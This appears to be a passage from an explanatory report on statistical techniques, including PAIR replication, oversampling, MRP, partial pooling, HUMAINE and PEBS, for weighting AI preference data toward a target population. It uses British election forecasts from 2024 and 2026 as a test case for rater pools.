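Developers can copy ratings from underrepresented groups instead of changing the training objective. Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) call this Population-Aligned Instance Replication in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*. They calculate poststratification weights, multiply them by a constant, round them to whole numbers, and include each rating as many times as its rounded weight. This produces a pseudo-population, a dataset with the same mix of groups as the real population.

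The researchers tested PAIR on 3,000 tweets, using 12 real ratings of each to estimate how often people found it offensive. They then assumed a population of raters that was half lenient and half strict. With an offset of 20 points, a tweet that half of the real raters called offensive would offend 30 percent of lenient raters and 70 percent of strict ones. They tried offsets from 5 to 30 points and simulated four training sets for each.

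| Training set | Lenient ratings per tweet | Strict ratings per tweet |
|---|---|---|
| Representative | 6 | 6 |
| Unbalanced | 6 | 3 |
| More unbalanced | 9 | 3 |
| PAIR | 6 | 3, each used twice |

They trained RoBERTa, a small language model, five times on each set, with a different random seed each time. They used 2,000 tweets for training and 500 for testing, and measured how far the model's predicted probability was from the share of real raters who found a tweet offensive.

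The model trained with PAIR did about as well as the one trained on representative data, and its error did not grow with the offset. The unbalanced models' errors did grow, because with nine lenient ratings and three strict ones, the average is too low by half the offset, or 15 points at the largest setting. Yet the models differed little in F1 score, which measures how accurately they sorted tweets into offensive and inoffensive. A developer who checked only such yes-or-no decisions could miss the bias.

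PAIR did not help with hate speech, which raters reported in only 16.7 percent of their ratings. The researchers suspect this left too few positive ratings to learn from. But on tweets where 40 to 60 percent of raters had said yes, PAIR improved the predicted probabilities for both hate speech and offensive language.

The simulation made the task easy in two ways. Only a rater's known type affected their ratings, so the assumption about cells was true by design. Every tweet also had at least three strict ratings, so the test shows little about groups with very few ratings.

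Copying also makes a dataset look larger than it is. In the original three-group example, multiplying the weights by 1.5 and rounding gives 1, 5 and 11 copies, or 1,520 records from 1,000 people. Counting the copies as people would give a margin of ±2.5 points, but the effective sample is still 434, so the margin is ±4.7. Multiplying first matters because rounding the original weights would leave the largest group with 69 percent of the records.

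### Recruiting more people from small groups

Recruiting more raters from a small group adds information that weights and copies can't provide. Pollsters oversample by recruiting extra people from a small group, then weighting the group back to its true share. For its 2026 survey, Pew Research Center selected every eligible panel member who was Asian or under 30, but only a sample of the others. The 544 Asian respondents had a margin of error of ±6.0 points, compared with ±1.4 for the whole survey.

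In the five-group example, adding 40 raters from each small group, 120 in total, raises the effective sample from 309 to 744. Recruiting 120 raters through the original channel instead would raise it only to about 346 on average, and reaching 744 that way would take about 1,400 extra raters. The table compares this with building a new pool of 1,000.

| Pool | Raters in the five groups | Effective sample | Margin for the group that had two raters |
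|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 900 / 80 / 14 / 4 / 2 | 309 | Too few to estimate |
| 40 more from each small group | 900 / 80 / 54 / 44 / 42 | 744 | ±15 points |
| New pool, in proportion | 600 / 250 / 50 / 50 / 50 | 1,000 | ±14 points |
| New pool, equal groups | 200 / 200 / 200 / 200 / 200 | 465 | ±7 points |

A proportional pool gives the most precise overall average, but it would need about 5,300 raters to estimate each group that makes up 5 percent of the population to within 6 percentage points. Recruiting equal numbers from each group suits a developer who wants to know what each group prefers, or to train a separate model for each. For a single shared model, adding raters to the groups with the fewest is usually a better use of money, even if those raters cost several times as much to recruit.

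New recruits must still resemble the rest of their group. Pew warns that its results for Asian adults represent only those who speak English. Developers can search for missing raters by age, language or religion, but they can't oversample a preference group with no visible trait until its members have rated something.

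## Multilevel models that estimate small groups

Weighting can give a group with two raters its proper influence, but the estimate of what the group wants still depends on those two people. Multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP) also uses the answers of everyone else in the pool. If a pool contains no rural women over 55, its other rural people, women and older people still provide some evidence about what that group would prefer. Pollsters developed the method to estimate opinion in American states from national surveys, which often include very few people from small states.

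### The method in four steps

Suppose a developer wants to know what share of users prefer answer A to answer B.

1. Choose the cells. The developer divides users by traits that probably affect the choice. Six age bands, four levels of education and 20 countries make 480 cells.
2. Fit a multilevel model to the raters' choices. In its simplest form, it has a baseline and one adjustment for each age band, level of education and country, or 31 numbers instead of 480:

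 P(rater prefers A) = σ(baseline + age adjustment + education adjustment + country adjustment)

 Here σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model. The model assumes that each set of adjustments follows a normal distribution around zero, and it learns from the data how wide that distribution is.
3. Predict every cell. Adding the relevant adjustments to the baseline gives a probability for each of the 480 cells, including empty ones.
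4. Average by population share. If cell c contains N_c users, and the model predicts that a share θ_c of them prefer A, then

 estimate = sum of (N_c × θ_c) / sum of N_c

Summing over only some of the cells gives an estimate for part of the population, such as Brazilians over 55.

The last step of MRP is ordinary poststratification, whose formula is true by definition, as Gelman (2014) points out in *How Bayesian Analysis Cracked the Red-State, Blue-State Problem*. MRP differs from weighting in using the model's prediction for each cell instead of the cell's raw average. Both methods require the number of people in each cell. Gelman calculated the number of voters in a cell by multiplying the number of adults by the estimated share who vote. A developer could similarly multiply each cell's census count by the estimated share who use its chatbot.

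Gelman and Little (1997), in *Postratification into many categories using hierarchical logistic regression*, fitted a multilevel model to American pre-election polls, with many more cells than classical methods allow. Park, Gelman and Bafumi (2004), in *Bayesian Multilevel Estimation with Poststratification*, applied the approach to polls from 1988 and 1992. Its estimates were closer to the actual state results than those from the models political scientists commonly used, though the researchers expected it to be most useful for measuring opinion on issues. *How do we estimate public opinion in the states?* compares this approach, multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP), with splitting pooled national polls by state, using more than 100 surveys about same-sex marriage. Both worked well in good conditions, but MRP was better with small samples.

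MRP can also use facts about a group as a whole. Gelman's model predicted each state's politics partly from its average income, its region and its previous vote. The estimate for a state with few respondents therefore moved toward the figure for similar states, not toward the national average.

Like weighting, MRP can't correct for ways raters differ from other people with the same traits, such as paid raters hurrying through the work. A large pool of raters doesn't solve this. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (Kawano, Vedensky and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of 3 million volunteers from a population of 300 million. If the correlation between taking part and giving a particular answer is 0.005, the volunteers' unadjusted average is only about as accurate as the average from a random sample of 400.

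### Partial pooling by hand

The model's treatment of small groups is called partial pooling. It pulls a group's estimate toward what the rest of the data predicts, more strongly the less data the group has. In a simplified form,

estimate = w × group's own average + (1 − w) × model's prediction

w = between-cell variance / (between-cell variance + response variance / number of raters)

Suppose cells typically differ from the model's predictions by 10 percentage points, which is a between-cell variance of 0.01. The response variance is 0.25, the value for a yes-or-no choice on which people are evenly divided. The model predicts that 50 percent of one cell will prefer A, but 80 percent of the cell's raters do. With five raters, w is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.25/5), or one sixth, so the estimate moves one sixth of the way from 50 to 80 percent.

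| Raters in the cell | Weight on their own answers | Estimate | Typical error without pooling | Typical error with pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17% | 55% | 22 points | 9 points |
| 20 | 44% | 63% | 11 points | 7 points |
| 500 | 95% | 79% | 2 points | 2 points |

With these variances, the model's prediction counts as much as 25 extra raters. Five real raters at 80 percent and 25 imaginary ones at 50 percent average out at 55 percent. Pooling therefore makes five raters as informative as 30 on average, but it hardly affects a cell that already has 500. (A real MRP model works on the logistic scale and estimates everything together, so its figures would differ slightly.)

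Pooling also makes estimates more stable for the groups with the fewest raters. In the earlier example with five groups, the overall result moved by 2.5 points when one of the two raters in the group with the fewest raters changed their mind. With pooling and the variances used here, it would move by about 0.2 points.

The errors in the table are averages over many cells, and they are larger for a group that really is unusual. If the true figure in the example is 80 percent, a cell with five raters has a typical error of 25 points with pooling and 22 without it. With 20 raters, the error is 17 points with pooling and 11 without it. The model would also be overconfident about this group. With five raters at 80 percent, its estimate would be 55 percent, ±18 points, which excludes the true figure.

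Pooling makes a cell's estimate worse, on average, when the cell's true figure differs from the prediction by more than

√(2 × between-cell variance + response variance / number of raters)

This is about 26 points for cells with five raters and 18 points for cells with 20. If deviations follow a normal distribution, fewer than 1% of cells with five raters deviate that much, compared with about 7% of cells with 20. Pooling helps most small groups but hurts those whose preferences differ most from what their traits suggest.

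Even when the model is correct, its estimates make groups look more alike than they are, an error known as attenuation. In the example, true cell figures differ from the predictions by 10 points on average. With five raters per cell, the pooled estimates differ from the predictions by only about 4 points, while the raw averages differ by 24. A developer should not take similar pooled estimates across many cells with few raters as evidence that the groups agree.

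The model estimates the between-cell variance from the data. If the averages of cells with five raters have a variance of 0.06 around the predictions, chance accounts for 0.05 and real differences for the remaining 0.01. If the other cells varied more and the between-cell variance were 0.04, the same five raters would raise their cell's estimate to 63 percent instead of 55. So a small group's estimate depends partly on how much the other groups vary, and the model pulls the estimate for a single distinctive minority in an otherwise uniform population strongly toward the majority. Recruiting more raters from that minority reduces this pull, as does adding to the model a trait that predicts how its members differ.

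### HUMAINE

HUMAINE uses partial pooling and poststratification to rank chatbots. For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Nora Petrova, Andrew Gordon and Enzo Blindow recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain and had them compare 28 language models. Each rater chose a topic and sent the same messages to two anonymous models side by side, at least three times. The rater then picked a winner or declared a tie on four qualities and overall. This produced 119,890 judgments.

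The researchers recruited by age, ethnicity and political affiliation within each country, making 22 overlapping groups with 1,848 to 2,636 comparisons each. That sounds like plenty, but it is only about 130 to 190 comparisons per language model in each group. The statistical model therefore gives every language model a general skill and partially pools its adjustments for different groups. For a particular rater,

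group effect = age adjustment + ethnicity adjustment + politics adjustment

lead of X over Y = (skill of X − skill of Y) + (group effect for X − group effect for Y) / √3

Dividing by √3 keeps the three adjustments together on the same scale as one. With L for the lead, the chances of the three outcomes are

P(X wins) = e^L / Z, P(tie) = ν / Z, P(Y wins) = e^−L / Z, where Z = e^L + e^−L + ν

The number ν measures how readily raters declare a tie on a given quality. When judging the overall winner, raters declared a tie 10 percent of the time, which corresponds to a ν of 0.22 if the two models are equal. For trust, ethics and safety, they declared a tie 65 percent of the time, which corresponds to about 3.7. A model with a lead of 0.5 therefore wins 67 percent of comparisons and loses 25 percent on the overall judgment, but wins 28 percent and loses 10 percent on trust. Petrova and colleagues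 suggest that ordinary conversations seldom give people a reason to judge safety. A forced choice would have hidden this by turning most of those ties into wins and losses.

To represent the population, the researchers weight each language model's group adjustments by population share, average them, and add the result to the model's skill. They describe the shares as census data, but censuses rarely record party support, so the political shares presumably come from another source.

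HUMAINE averages the predictions across cells and then works out who would win, whereas standard MRP turns each cell's prediction into a probability before averaging. The order can change the winner when groups differ a lot, but it hardly matters when they differ a little. In the earlier case of a small gain for many and a large loss for a few, averaging probabilities puts the contested answer narrowly ahead, while averaging the groups' leads first puts the refusal ahead, in line with average utility. Averaging first gives that result only if the data identify the two groups and partial pooling doesn't shrink the minority's strong preference too much.

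Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in 2025, came first overall, with a 95.6 percent probability of being the best of the 28 models. Age made the most difference to the rankings, moving a model 2.8 places on average. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55. In Britain it fell from second in the younger group to tenth in the older one. Many models lower in the table had nearly equal scores, so a shift of two or three places there may reflect a very small difference in preference.

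All three researchers work for Prolific, which recruited the raters and sells access to such raters. Their conclusion that developers need demographically varied raters suits the company's business, although the dataset is public and others can check the analysis. Because all the raters came from one platform, the data also can't show whether paid participants differ from other users of the same age, ethnicity and politics.

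### What an additive model misses

HUMAINE's model adds up the effects of age, ethnicity and politics, so it can't represent a preference found only among people with a particular combination of two traits. Suppose two age groups and two parties form four cells of equal size. Half of the people in each of three cells prefer A, but 90 percent of older supporters of the second party do. A simple additive model would underestimate support for A in that cell at 80 percent, overestimate it at 60 percent in each cell that shares one of its traits, and underestimate it at 40 percent in the remaining cell.

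Gelman ran into the same problem when modeling income and voting. In Texas, rich people were much more likely to vote Republican than poor people, while in New York and California income made almost no difference. A model with one income effect for the whole country could not represent this, so Gelman let the effect vary by state and partially pooled the state effects.

Petrova and colleagues looked for interactions in how often different groups declared ties. In the United States, interactions between age and politics explained only 7 percent of the variation between cells, but those between age and ethnicity explained 41 percent. Even so, no American cell deviated from the additive pattern by more than 2 percentage points. The largest British deviation was 8.5 points, for a combination of politics and ethnicity, but some of those cells were tiny. Black supporters of Reform UK, for example,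 contributed only 26 observations, few enough for chance alone to move a tie rate of 10 percent by 11 or 12 points.

Tie rates are a weak test because two groups can declare ties equally often and prefer opposite models. The researchers kept the additive model partly because combinations of all three traits had a median of only 105 observations. Pairs of traits had medians of 400 to 650, which they consider enough in theory for a multilevel model. A natural next step would be to add partially pooled effects for pairs of traits, though a rare combination would still need strong evidence for its estimate to differ much from the additive model's.

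### PEBS, which pools individual raters

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, applies partial pooling to individual raters instead of demographic groups. Some people give nearly every answer a high score, and some use only the middle of the scale. PEBS therefore converts a reward model's score into each rater's own scale:

rater's score = slope × reward model's score + offset

The method first fits a slope and an offset to each rater's past scores, then pulls both toward the population average, using the same weighting formula as for cells. In PRISM, raters' offsets had a standard deviation of about 11 points out of 100, and individual scores varied by about 23.5 points around the predictions. The offset estimated from a rater's own scores therefore gets half the weight after about five ratings and 90 percent after about 43.

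Raj tested this on 1,394 PRISM raters by predicting scores that the method had not used.

| Conversion | Typical error (out of 100) | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| The same for everyone | 25.5 | – |
| Fitted separately to each rater | 23.7 | 7.0% |
| Partially pooled (PEBS) | 23.3 | 8.6% |

PEBS did better than the shared conversion once a rater had given five ratings, while separate fits needed 20. With around three ratings per rater, PEBS did worse than treating everyone alike. In a stricter test that held out whole conversations, its gain fell to 5.9 percent, compared with 8.1 percent for a rival method that sorts raters into learned types. On the harm ratings in PluriHarms, PEBS's gain was 9.7 percent.

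PEBS did not improve accuracy on comparisons between answers, which stayed at 68.3 percent. As long as the slope is positive, converting the scores doesn't change their order, so PEBS predicts the same winner as before. Most of the reduction in error came from the offsets, which cancel out in comparisons. Adjusting the offsets alone reduced the error by 7.5 percent.

Raj also used the corrected scores to relabel preference pairs, then trained new models on them with DPO. Accuracy on pairs from new raters rose by 12.9 percentage points for a Mistral model over seven runs, and by 8.8 points for a Llama model in a single run. This result is more relevant to training because relabeling can change which answer counts as preferred.

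PEBS helped 71.9 percent of raters and hurt 28.1 percent. It moves its estimates for people with few ratings furthest toward the average, so if a small group's members rate less often than others, it weakens their differences most. Raj recommends checking its effect on minority raters when unusual views matter to a decision. Weighting by demographic traits wouldn't have improved results as much, because only gender, of six traits tested, had a clear relationship with the offset, and it explained less than 2 percent of the variation.

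### Borrowing from neighboring groups

Ordinary MRP treats age bands as unrelated categories, so it pulls the oldest band toward the average for all ages. Gao and colleagues use structured priors, which link neighboring categories. In one version, each band's adjustment follows a normal distribution centered on ρ times the previous band's adjustment. The bands are unrelated when ρ is 0, and the model becomes a random walk when ρ is 1, with each band's adjustment centered on the previous one.

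Suppose support for A rises steadily with age, averaging 50 percent overall and 60 percent in the second-oldest band. The oldest band has five raters, and 70 percent of their comparisons favor A. With the variances from the earlier example, pulling the oldest band's estimate toward the overall average gives 53 percent, while pulling it toward the neighboring band gives 62 percent. The second estimate is more sensible if the trend continues into the oldest band, but worse if opinion changes abruptly there.

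Gao and colleagues tested the idea on simulated surveys with 12 age groups, 51 states (counting Washington, D.C.) and four income levels, varying how well the samples represented people aged 61 to 80. The simulated opinions either rose with age, peaked in middle age or dipped in middle age. The random walk gave the least biased subgroup estimates in these tests.

This approach would suit comparisons of AI answers, since age mattered most in HUMAINE, which used only three wide age groups for each country. Developers could use narrower bands without having to estimate each one from only its own few raters. The approach should also work for how often people use a chatbot, because that has a natural order too. It is less useful for religion or party, where someone would first have to decide which groups resemble each other.

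### Estimating combinations of preferences

Several choices together define a preference group, and estimating each choice separately doesn't reveal how they overlap. If 60 percent of users want short answers and 60 percent want cautious ones, anywhere from 20 to 60 percent could want both. In *Multivariate MRP*, Goplerud and Auslen (2025) estimate such combinations directly by treating every possible set of answers as one category. For example, a question with three party options and a yes-or-no policy question make six categories. A multilevel model predicts each category's share in every cell, and poststratification works as usual.

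They tested the method on questions such as how many Democrats and Republicans in each state oppose restrictions on abortion. It performed about as well as existing two-stage methods. Adding past levels of party support in each state improved the estimates considerably.

For AI training, this could partly make up for the lack of a census of preference groups. A developer could ask the same raters about length, caution and tone, then estimate how common each combination of preferences is among users. The number of combinations grows quickly, though, and ten yes-or-no questions produce 1,024. Every rater also has to answer the same questions, which rules out using PRISM.

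### When the joint table is missing

When a developer knows only the totals for each trait, raking estimates the cell sizes from how traits combine in the rater pool. *Bounding MrP* (Marbach, 2026) instead calculates the lowest and highest estimates that fit the known totals. It keeps the model's prediction for each cell fixed and uses an optimization program to search all possible cell sizes.

In the four-cell example, suppose half of users are older and half support the second party, but nobody knows how many are both. If a share x of all users are both, support for A is 50 + 40x percent, because support in that cell is 40 points higher than in the others. That share can be anything from 0 to one half, so support for A lies between 50 and 70 percent. More raters would make the cell estimates more precise, but this range would remain until someone measured the overlap.

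The additive version of the same example gives 60 percent whatever the overlap is. When effects are additive, only the totals for each trait are needed, so HUMAINE can weight age, ethnicity and politics separately. However, its model can't detect preferences that depend on a combination of traits, for which the overlap would matter.

Marbach tested the bounds on four Swiss referendums in 26 cantons. The census gave the joint distribution of age, gender and education, and election results gave party support separately. In three of the four referendums, even the least accurate set of estimates within the bounds was closer to the actual votes than the estimates from ordinary MRP without party as a trait. The bounds were narrow partly because the model had no interactions between party and the other traits, and adding these interactions widened the bounds substantially.

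These bounds could apply to AI comparisons with little change, because the calculation needs only a prediction for each cell and some known totals. A developer might have usage records for its customers and a separate survey of their politics, but no joint table of the two. If A leads B throughout the range, the missing table doesn't affect the choice between them. If A leads in only part of the range, the developer needs better population data before relying on the estimate.

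### From a poll question to a reward model

MRP works best when many people answer the same question. HUMAINE comes close, because 28 language models form only 378 possible pairs. But a preference dataset can contain tens of thousands of pairs of answers, most of them judged by only one person each, so no multilevel model could estimate each pair in each cell. A reward model must also score answers that no rater has seen.

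A developer could instead let groups differ in how much they value features such as length or caution, and partially pool those differences:

score for a group = sum over features of (shared weight + group's adjustment) × amount of the feature

Averaging the scores, weighted by population share, would then give one reward model for everyone. The gain might be small, since Eldagla and colleagues found that similar personal adjustments added no accuracy on PRISM or Community Alignment. If the features leave out what a group cares about, pooling can't recover it.

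Standard MRP seems more useful for checking a reward model than for training one. A developer could ask 1,000 raters to judge the same 50 contested pairs, estimate the preferences of each cell, and look for groups whose preferred responses the reward model repeatedly scores lower. Because of attenuation, the developer should recruit more members of a small group before concluding that the group agrees with the reward model.

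## Election polls as a test of these methods

Feedback datasets don't contain the target population's true preferences, so nobody can check directly whether a multilevel model has estimated a small group correctly. But British pollsters, who use MRP to estimate the vote in each constituency (a district that elects one member of Parliament), can compare every estimate with an official count after polling day. Like feedback datasets, their surveys include few people from each group. A survey of 20,000 people includes, on average, only about 32 from each of Great Britain's 632 constituencies.

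The general election of July 2024 was a hard test because voters split among many parties. According to *The Most Disproportionate UK Election* (Miori and Green, 2025), it was the most fragmented British election on record, and the two largest parties, Labour and the Conservatives, had their lowest combined share of the vote. The effective number of parties, by votes, was about 4.5. The candidate with the most votes wins a constituency however small the lead, so seats did not follow votes closely. Labour won 411 of 650 seats with just under 34 percent of the vote. Reform UK, a right-wing party with little electoral history, won 14.3 percent of the vote and five seats, while the Liberal Democrats won 12.2 percent and 72 seats.

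### Survation's forecast

*2024 general election MRP model post-mortem* (Hanretty, 2024) is a frank review of how MRP performed, based on a model that Hanretty helped build for the pollster Survation. The seat counts date from the day after the election, so a few differ by one from the final results.

| Party | Forecast | 95% interval | Seats won | Forecast rerun with true national shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
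| Labour | 470 | 439–500 | 411 | 406 |
| Conservative | 68 | 40–100 | 121 | 112 |
| Liberal Democrat | 59 | 48–70 | 71 | 66 |
| Reform UK | 15 | 5–27 | 4 | 17 |
| Scottish National Party (SNP) | 14 | 7–23 | 10 | 15 |
| Green | 4 | 1–7 | 4 | 8 |
| Plaid Cymru (Welsh nationalist) | 3 | 1–5 | 4 | 4 |
| Others | 0 | 0–1 | 6 | 2 |

Five of the eight results fell outside intervals that should each have missed only one time in 20. The misses are connected, because a seat one party loses goes to another, but the intervals were clearly too narrow. The model picked the right winner in 83.8 percent of constituencies and the wrong one in the other 100 or so.

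The forecast could have failed because its national vote shares were wrong, or because the model spread those votes wrongly across constituencies. It put Labour's national share at 40.7 percent, but the actual share was 34.7. To separate the two explanations, Hanretty weighted each respondent by their party's actual share divided by its forecast share, so a Labour supporter counted as 0.85 of a person and a Green supporter as 1.25. When Hanretty reran the model with these weights, every party except Reform finished inside its interval, as the last column of the table shows. Changing the rule for who counted as a likely voter made almost no difference. Dropping the older interviews left Labour's share much the same and would have put the Conservatives even further below their actual result. Hanretty tentatively concludes that the sample contained the wrong mix of people, and that the model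 turned votes into seats fairly well.

The reweighting shows that the sample leaned too far toward Labour, but not why. Some people may have changed their minds. YouGov, another pollster, questioned the same respondents before and after the election and found Labour's share 2.4 points lower afterwards, according to *Review into our performance at the 2024 UK general election* (2025) by Focaldata, a third pollster. Focaldata attributes much of the remaining error to political interest. People who follow politics closely are more likely to join survey panels, and in 2024 they were also more likely to support Labour. Focaldata's own final poll, which it never published, had Labour at 40.1 percent. Weighting by how people said they had voted in 2019 would have lowered that to 39.3, and weighting by political interest as well would have lowered it to 38.2. Together, the two corrections remove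 about a third of the error.

The other forecasters made the same mistake. Rosenbaum's *Election prediction models* lists 13 models that made predictions for every constituency. All 13 overestimated Labour's seats, with forecasts ranging from 418 to 516. Averaging them gives 449 seats, which is still 37 too many.

### Small parties and unusual places

Attenuation, the error that makes groups look too alike, means in an election that a party does better than forecast where it is strong and worse where it is weak. After Hanretty corrected the national shares, there was no sign of attenuation for Labour, the Conservatives or the Liberal Democrats, but it remained for the Greens and Reform. Hanretty thinks the model did not reliably identify where those two parties were competitive, particularly Reform, whose predecessor had stood aside in some constituencies at the previous election and so left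 no reliable record. The corrected model still gave Reform 17 seats instead of four, probably because it gave the party a modest chance of winning in many constituencies.

Hanretty also compared the model with uniform swing, an old rule of thumb that adds the change in a party's national vote share to its previous share in each constituency. The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error) in a party's constituency vote share, in percentage points.

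| Party | MRP | Uniform swing |
|---|---|---|
| All parties | 5.55 | 7.61 |
| Labour | 8.36 | 11.34 |
| Conservative | 4.39 | 8.15 |
| Liberal Democrat | 5.31 | 6.49 |
| Reform UK | 4.34 | 5.98 |
| Green | 4.54 | 4.49 |
| SNP | 4.26 | 3.60 |
| Plaid Cymru | 6.22 | 3.84 |

MRP did clearly better than uniform swing overall, but its advantage came from the larger parties and Reform. It did no better for the Greens and worse for the two nationalist parties. Correcting the national shares didn't change this pattern, which the overall error doesn't show.

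Errors were also larger where more residents belonged to ethnic minorities. In Blackburn, one of the worst cases, the typical error was 21 points. Most of the constituencies with the largest errors had a strong independent candidate, whose support was hard to predict with a model built around national parties. YouGov, whose model was much more accurate overall, also reported underestimating Labour's losses in constituencies with many ethnic minority voters. Both models presumably relied on a past link between ethnicity and Labour voting that no longer held in some constituencies.

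The Liberal Democrats' results show how well the models found support that depends on local campaigning. The Week in Polls' *How did the MRPs cope with the Liberal Democrats?* (2024), by party member Mark Pack, checked 22 MRPs from 11 providers. In North Shropshire, which the party had gained at a by-election, its candidate won 53 percent of the vote and led by 31 points. Five of the eight models with a published forecast for the seat had predicted a different winner. Hanretty explains that Survation's model started from the previous general election, when the constituency had voted very differently. Survation left the seat out of its published list.

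Pack also found that the Electoral Calculus and Find Out Now model came close to the right number of Liberal Democrat seats mostly because its mistakes canceled out. YouGov got the total exactly right and miscalled only four seats involving the party.

### The dispute over unwinding

YouGov correctly predicted the winner in 92 percent of constituencies. It forecast 431 seats for Labour and 102 for the Conservatives, and every party's total fell within the range YouGov had given. YouGov attributes this accuracy to the quality of its own survey panel, with more than 150,000 people interviewed over three rounds, and to a correction for attenuation that it calls unwinding.

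Suppose a party's national support falls from 45 to 25 percent. If it loses 20 points everywhere (a uniform swing), its support in a stronghold falls from 60 to 40 percent. If it loses the same proportion of its vote everywhere, its support there falls to 33 percent. Attenuation pushes MRP estimates toward this proportional pattern, so they overstate how many of its safest seats a collapsing party will lose. When the Conservatives collapsed in 1997, the actual swings looked like an average of the two patterns, according to Focaldata's *Why are all the election MRPs so different*.

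Unwinding uses past elections to estimate how widely each party's share usually varies between constituencies, then spreads out the current estimates to match. As a simplified example, suppose a party averages 25 percent and its constituency estimates have a standard deviation of 8 points, but the standard deviation based on past elections is 10. Unwinding would then move an estimate of 33 percent to 35. YouGov says this helped it predict Conservative wins in seats such as Huntingdon and Broxbourne. But YouGov also had a smaller national error than Survation, overestimating Labour by about four points instead of six, so it is hard to say how much of its success came from unwinding.

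Hanretty thinks unwinding hides bad samples. A sample with too many Labour supporters makes the estimate of Conservative seats too low, unwinding raises it, and the total looks right because the two errors offset each other. Hanretty also argues that moving the estimates toward uniform swing could not help, because with the true national shares MRP's typical error was 5.08 points and uniform swing's was 7.07. That doesn't follow, since a blend of two methods can beat both. A small step toward uniform swing would reduce the error if the correlation between the two methods' errors were below about 0.72, but the post-mortem doesn't give that correlation. The better evidence for Hanretty's view is that in Survation's model the largest parties showed no attenuation once their national shares were right, so there was nothing to unwind for them.

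The Greens and Reform needed a correction but had the least history to base one on. Focaldata objects to unwinding because past patterns may not hold and are in some ways arbitrary. It called 87.3 percent of seats correctly with a basic adjustment, and has since developed a method called regradienting, which estimates the spread from the survey itself. In Focaldata's analysis after the election, regradienting gave more accurate results for five of the seven main parties.

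Spreading out the estimates also makes them less accurate, because it restores the overall variety without showing which groups are unusual. In the earlier example, the true values for cells with five raters differ from the model's predictions by 10 points on average. The pooled estimates differ from the predictions by only 4 points and have a typical error of about 9. Stretching them until they vary by 10 points magnifies the noise along with the real differences, which raises the typical error to about 11. A pollster counting seats may accept the larger error, since the count depends on how many constituencies are extreme. A developer who wants to know what one small group prefers should usually keep the pooled estimate, unless there is evidence that the pooling was too strong.

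### Parties with no past vote

In Spain's 2015 election, Podemos and Ciudadanos, two parties that had never held seats in the national parliament, won 109 of its 350 seats. Forecasters had no earlier results for them. *Bayesian forecasting of electoral outcomes with new parties' competition* (Garcia Montalvo, Papaspiliopoulos and Stumpf-Fetizon, 2019) therefore estimates the national level of support and its geographical pattern from separate data.

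1. An MRP model fitted to large government surveys estimated each party's share in every province, using 8,424 cells based on age, education, employment and other traits.
2. A separate model averaged the published national polls, with corrections for each pollster's habitual lean and for changes over time.
3. The researchers simulated many possible elections from the multilevel model, worked out the seats in each province, and gave more weight to simulations whose national shares were close to the polling average.

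They deliberately left the multilevel model vague about national support, so the polls largely determined the national vote shares and the surveys determined where the votes were. The forecasts were generally better than the alternatives they tested, especially at predicting seats. Hanretty's reweighting works the same way but uses the election result instead of the polls.

This is the closest parallel in polling to a newly discovered preference group. A developer could estimate a group's overall size from one carefully drawn sample and use a larger, less balanced pool to learn which users tend to belong to it. The method still needs traits that predict membership, so it can't locate a group spread evenly across every visible trait. Any error in the polling average also carries over into the forecast, and every forecaster in Britain had such an error in 2024.

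### The British forecasts of September 2026

Three pollsters published new MRPs within a few days of each other in late September 2026. Electoral Calculus' *MRP Poll September 2026* (2026) adjusts its headline figures for estimated tactical voting, in which people back a less preferred party to keep another one out. This adjustment raises Labour to 288 seats and cuts Reform to 84. The table uses Electoral Calculus' unadjusted figures, alongside those from More in Common (2026) and YouGov. YouGov's totals for the smaller parties come from *Reform to win less seats than Labour or Conservatives in bombshell poll* (Barber, 2026).

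| Party | YouGov | More in Common | Electoral Calculus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | 241 | 250 | 261 |
| Conservative | 130 | 125 | 145 |
| Reform UK | 123 | 147 | 127 |
| Liberal Democrat | 71 | 63 | 53 |
| SNP | 40 | 27 | 31 |
| Plaid Cymru | 15 | 6 | 6 |
| Green | 9 | 3 | 7 |

The comparison is still approximate, because YouGov words its voting question to pick up some tactical voting. All three models forecast Labour as the largest party without a majority, and their Labour totals are within 20 seats of each other, but they disagree about which party comes second. Relative to party size, they disagree most about the smallest parties, and one model forecasts three times as many Green seats as another. *2029 Is Likely To Be The Last Election Held Under FPTP* (Thompson, 2026) gives YouGov's range for the Liberal Democrats as 69 to 74 seats, and both other estimates fall outside it. A model's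 own range evidently leaves out much of the uncertainty that comes from the choice of model.

Changes over time were much larger than these disagreements. More in Common had Labour on 110 seats in July, before Andy Burnham became prime minister, and 250 in September. Electoral Calculus repeated its September survey three weeks later, and its *MRP Poll October 2026* (2026) puts Labour on 344 seats without tactical voting, up from 261. Labour's vote share rose from 24 to 27 percent, about twice what sampling alone would explain, before allowing for the weights.

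Only comparisons within one model isolate that kind of change. Survation's *First Past the Post, but only just* (2026) gave Labour 197 seats from interviews in late July. Comparing that with More in Common's September figure suggests a gain of 53 seats, but More in Common's own two polls show a gain of 140. Part of that gap comes from the different dates in July and part from the different models, and the totals alone don't show how much comes from each. Similarly, if a developer changes rater platforms between two rounds of feedback, the results alone don't show how much of an apparent shift in preferences comes from the change of platform.

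Small errors matter a lot in this contest. More in Common finds that 48 percent of seats would be won by less than five points, and that a two-point swing from Labour to Reform would make Reform the largest party. Survation's error in the gap between Labour and the Conservatives in 2024 was twice that size. YouGov and More in Common were more accurate than Electoral Calculus that year. According to *Evaluating Predictions for the General Election*, the typical error in a party's seat total was 10.2 for YouGov, 10.4 for More in Common and 26.4 for Electoral Calculus. But these figures cover only one election, and Electoral Calculus has since changed how it treats undecided voters.

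### What carries over to AI feedback

The main lesson for developers is that a pool can produce large errors when its members differ from other people with the same traits. Neither weighting nor MRP corrects this. Survation's largest error was in the national share, and its model carried that error into almost every constituency. If a rater pool overstates support for one kind of answer by six points, it will show a majority for that answer whenever true support is between 44 and 50 percent.

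Pollsters have an advantage over AI developers in dealing with this problem. Past vote is closely related to future vote, and official results give pollsters exact totals to match when they weight their samples. No comparable count exists for chatbot answers, because users have never all chosen between the same two answers. The closest substitute is weighting by how people use the chatbot, but developers would first have to establish which habits predict preferences.

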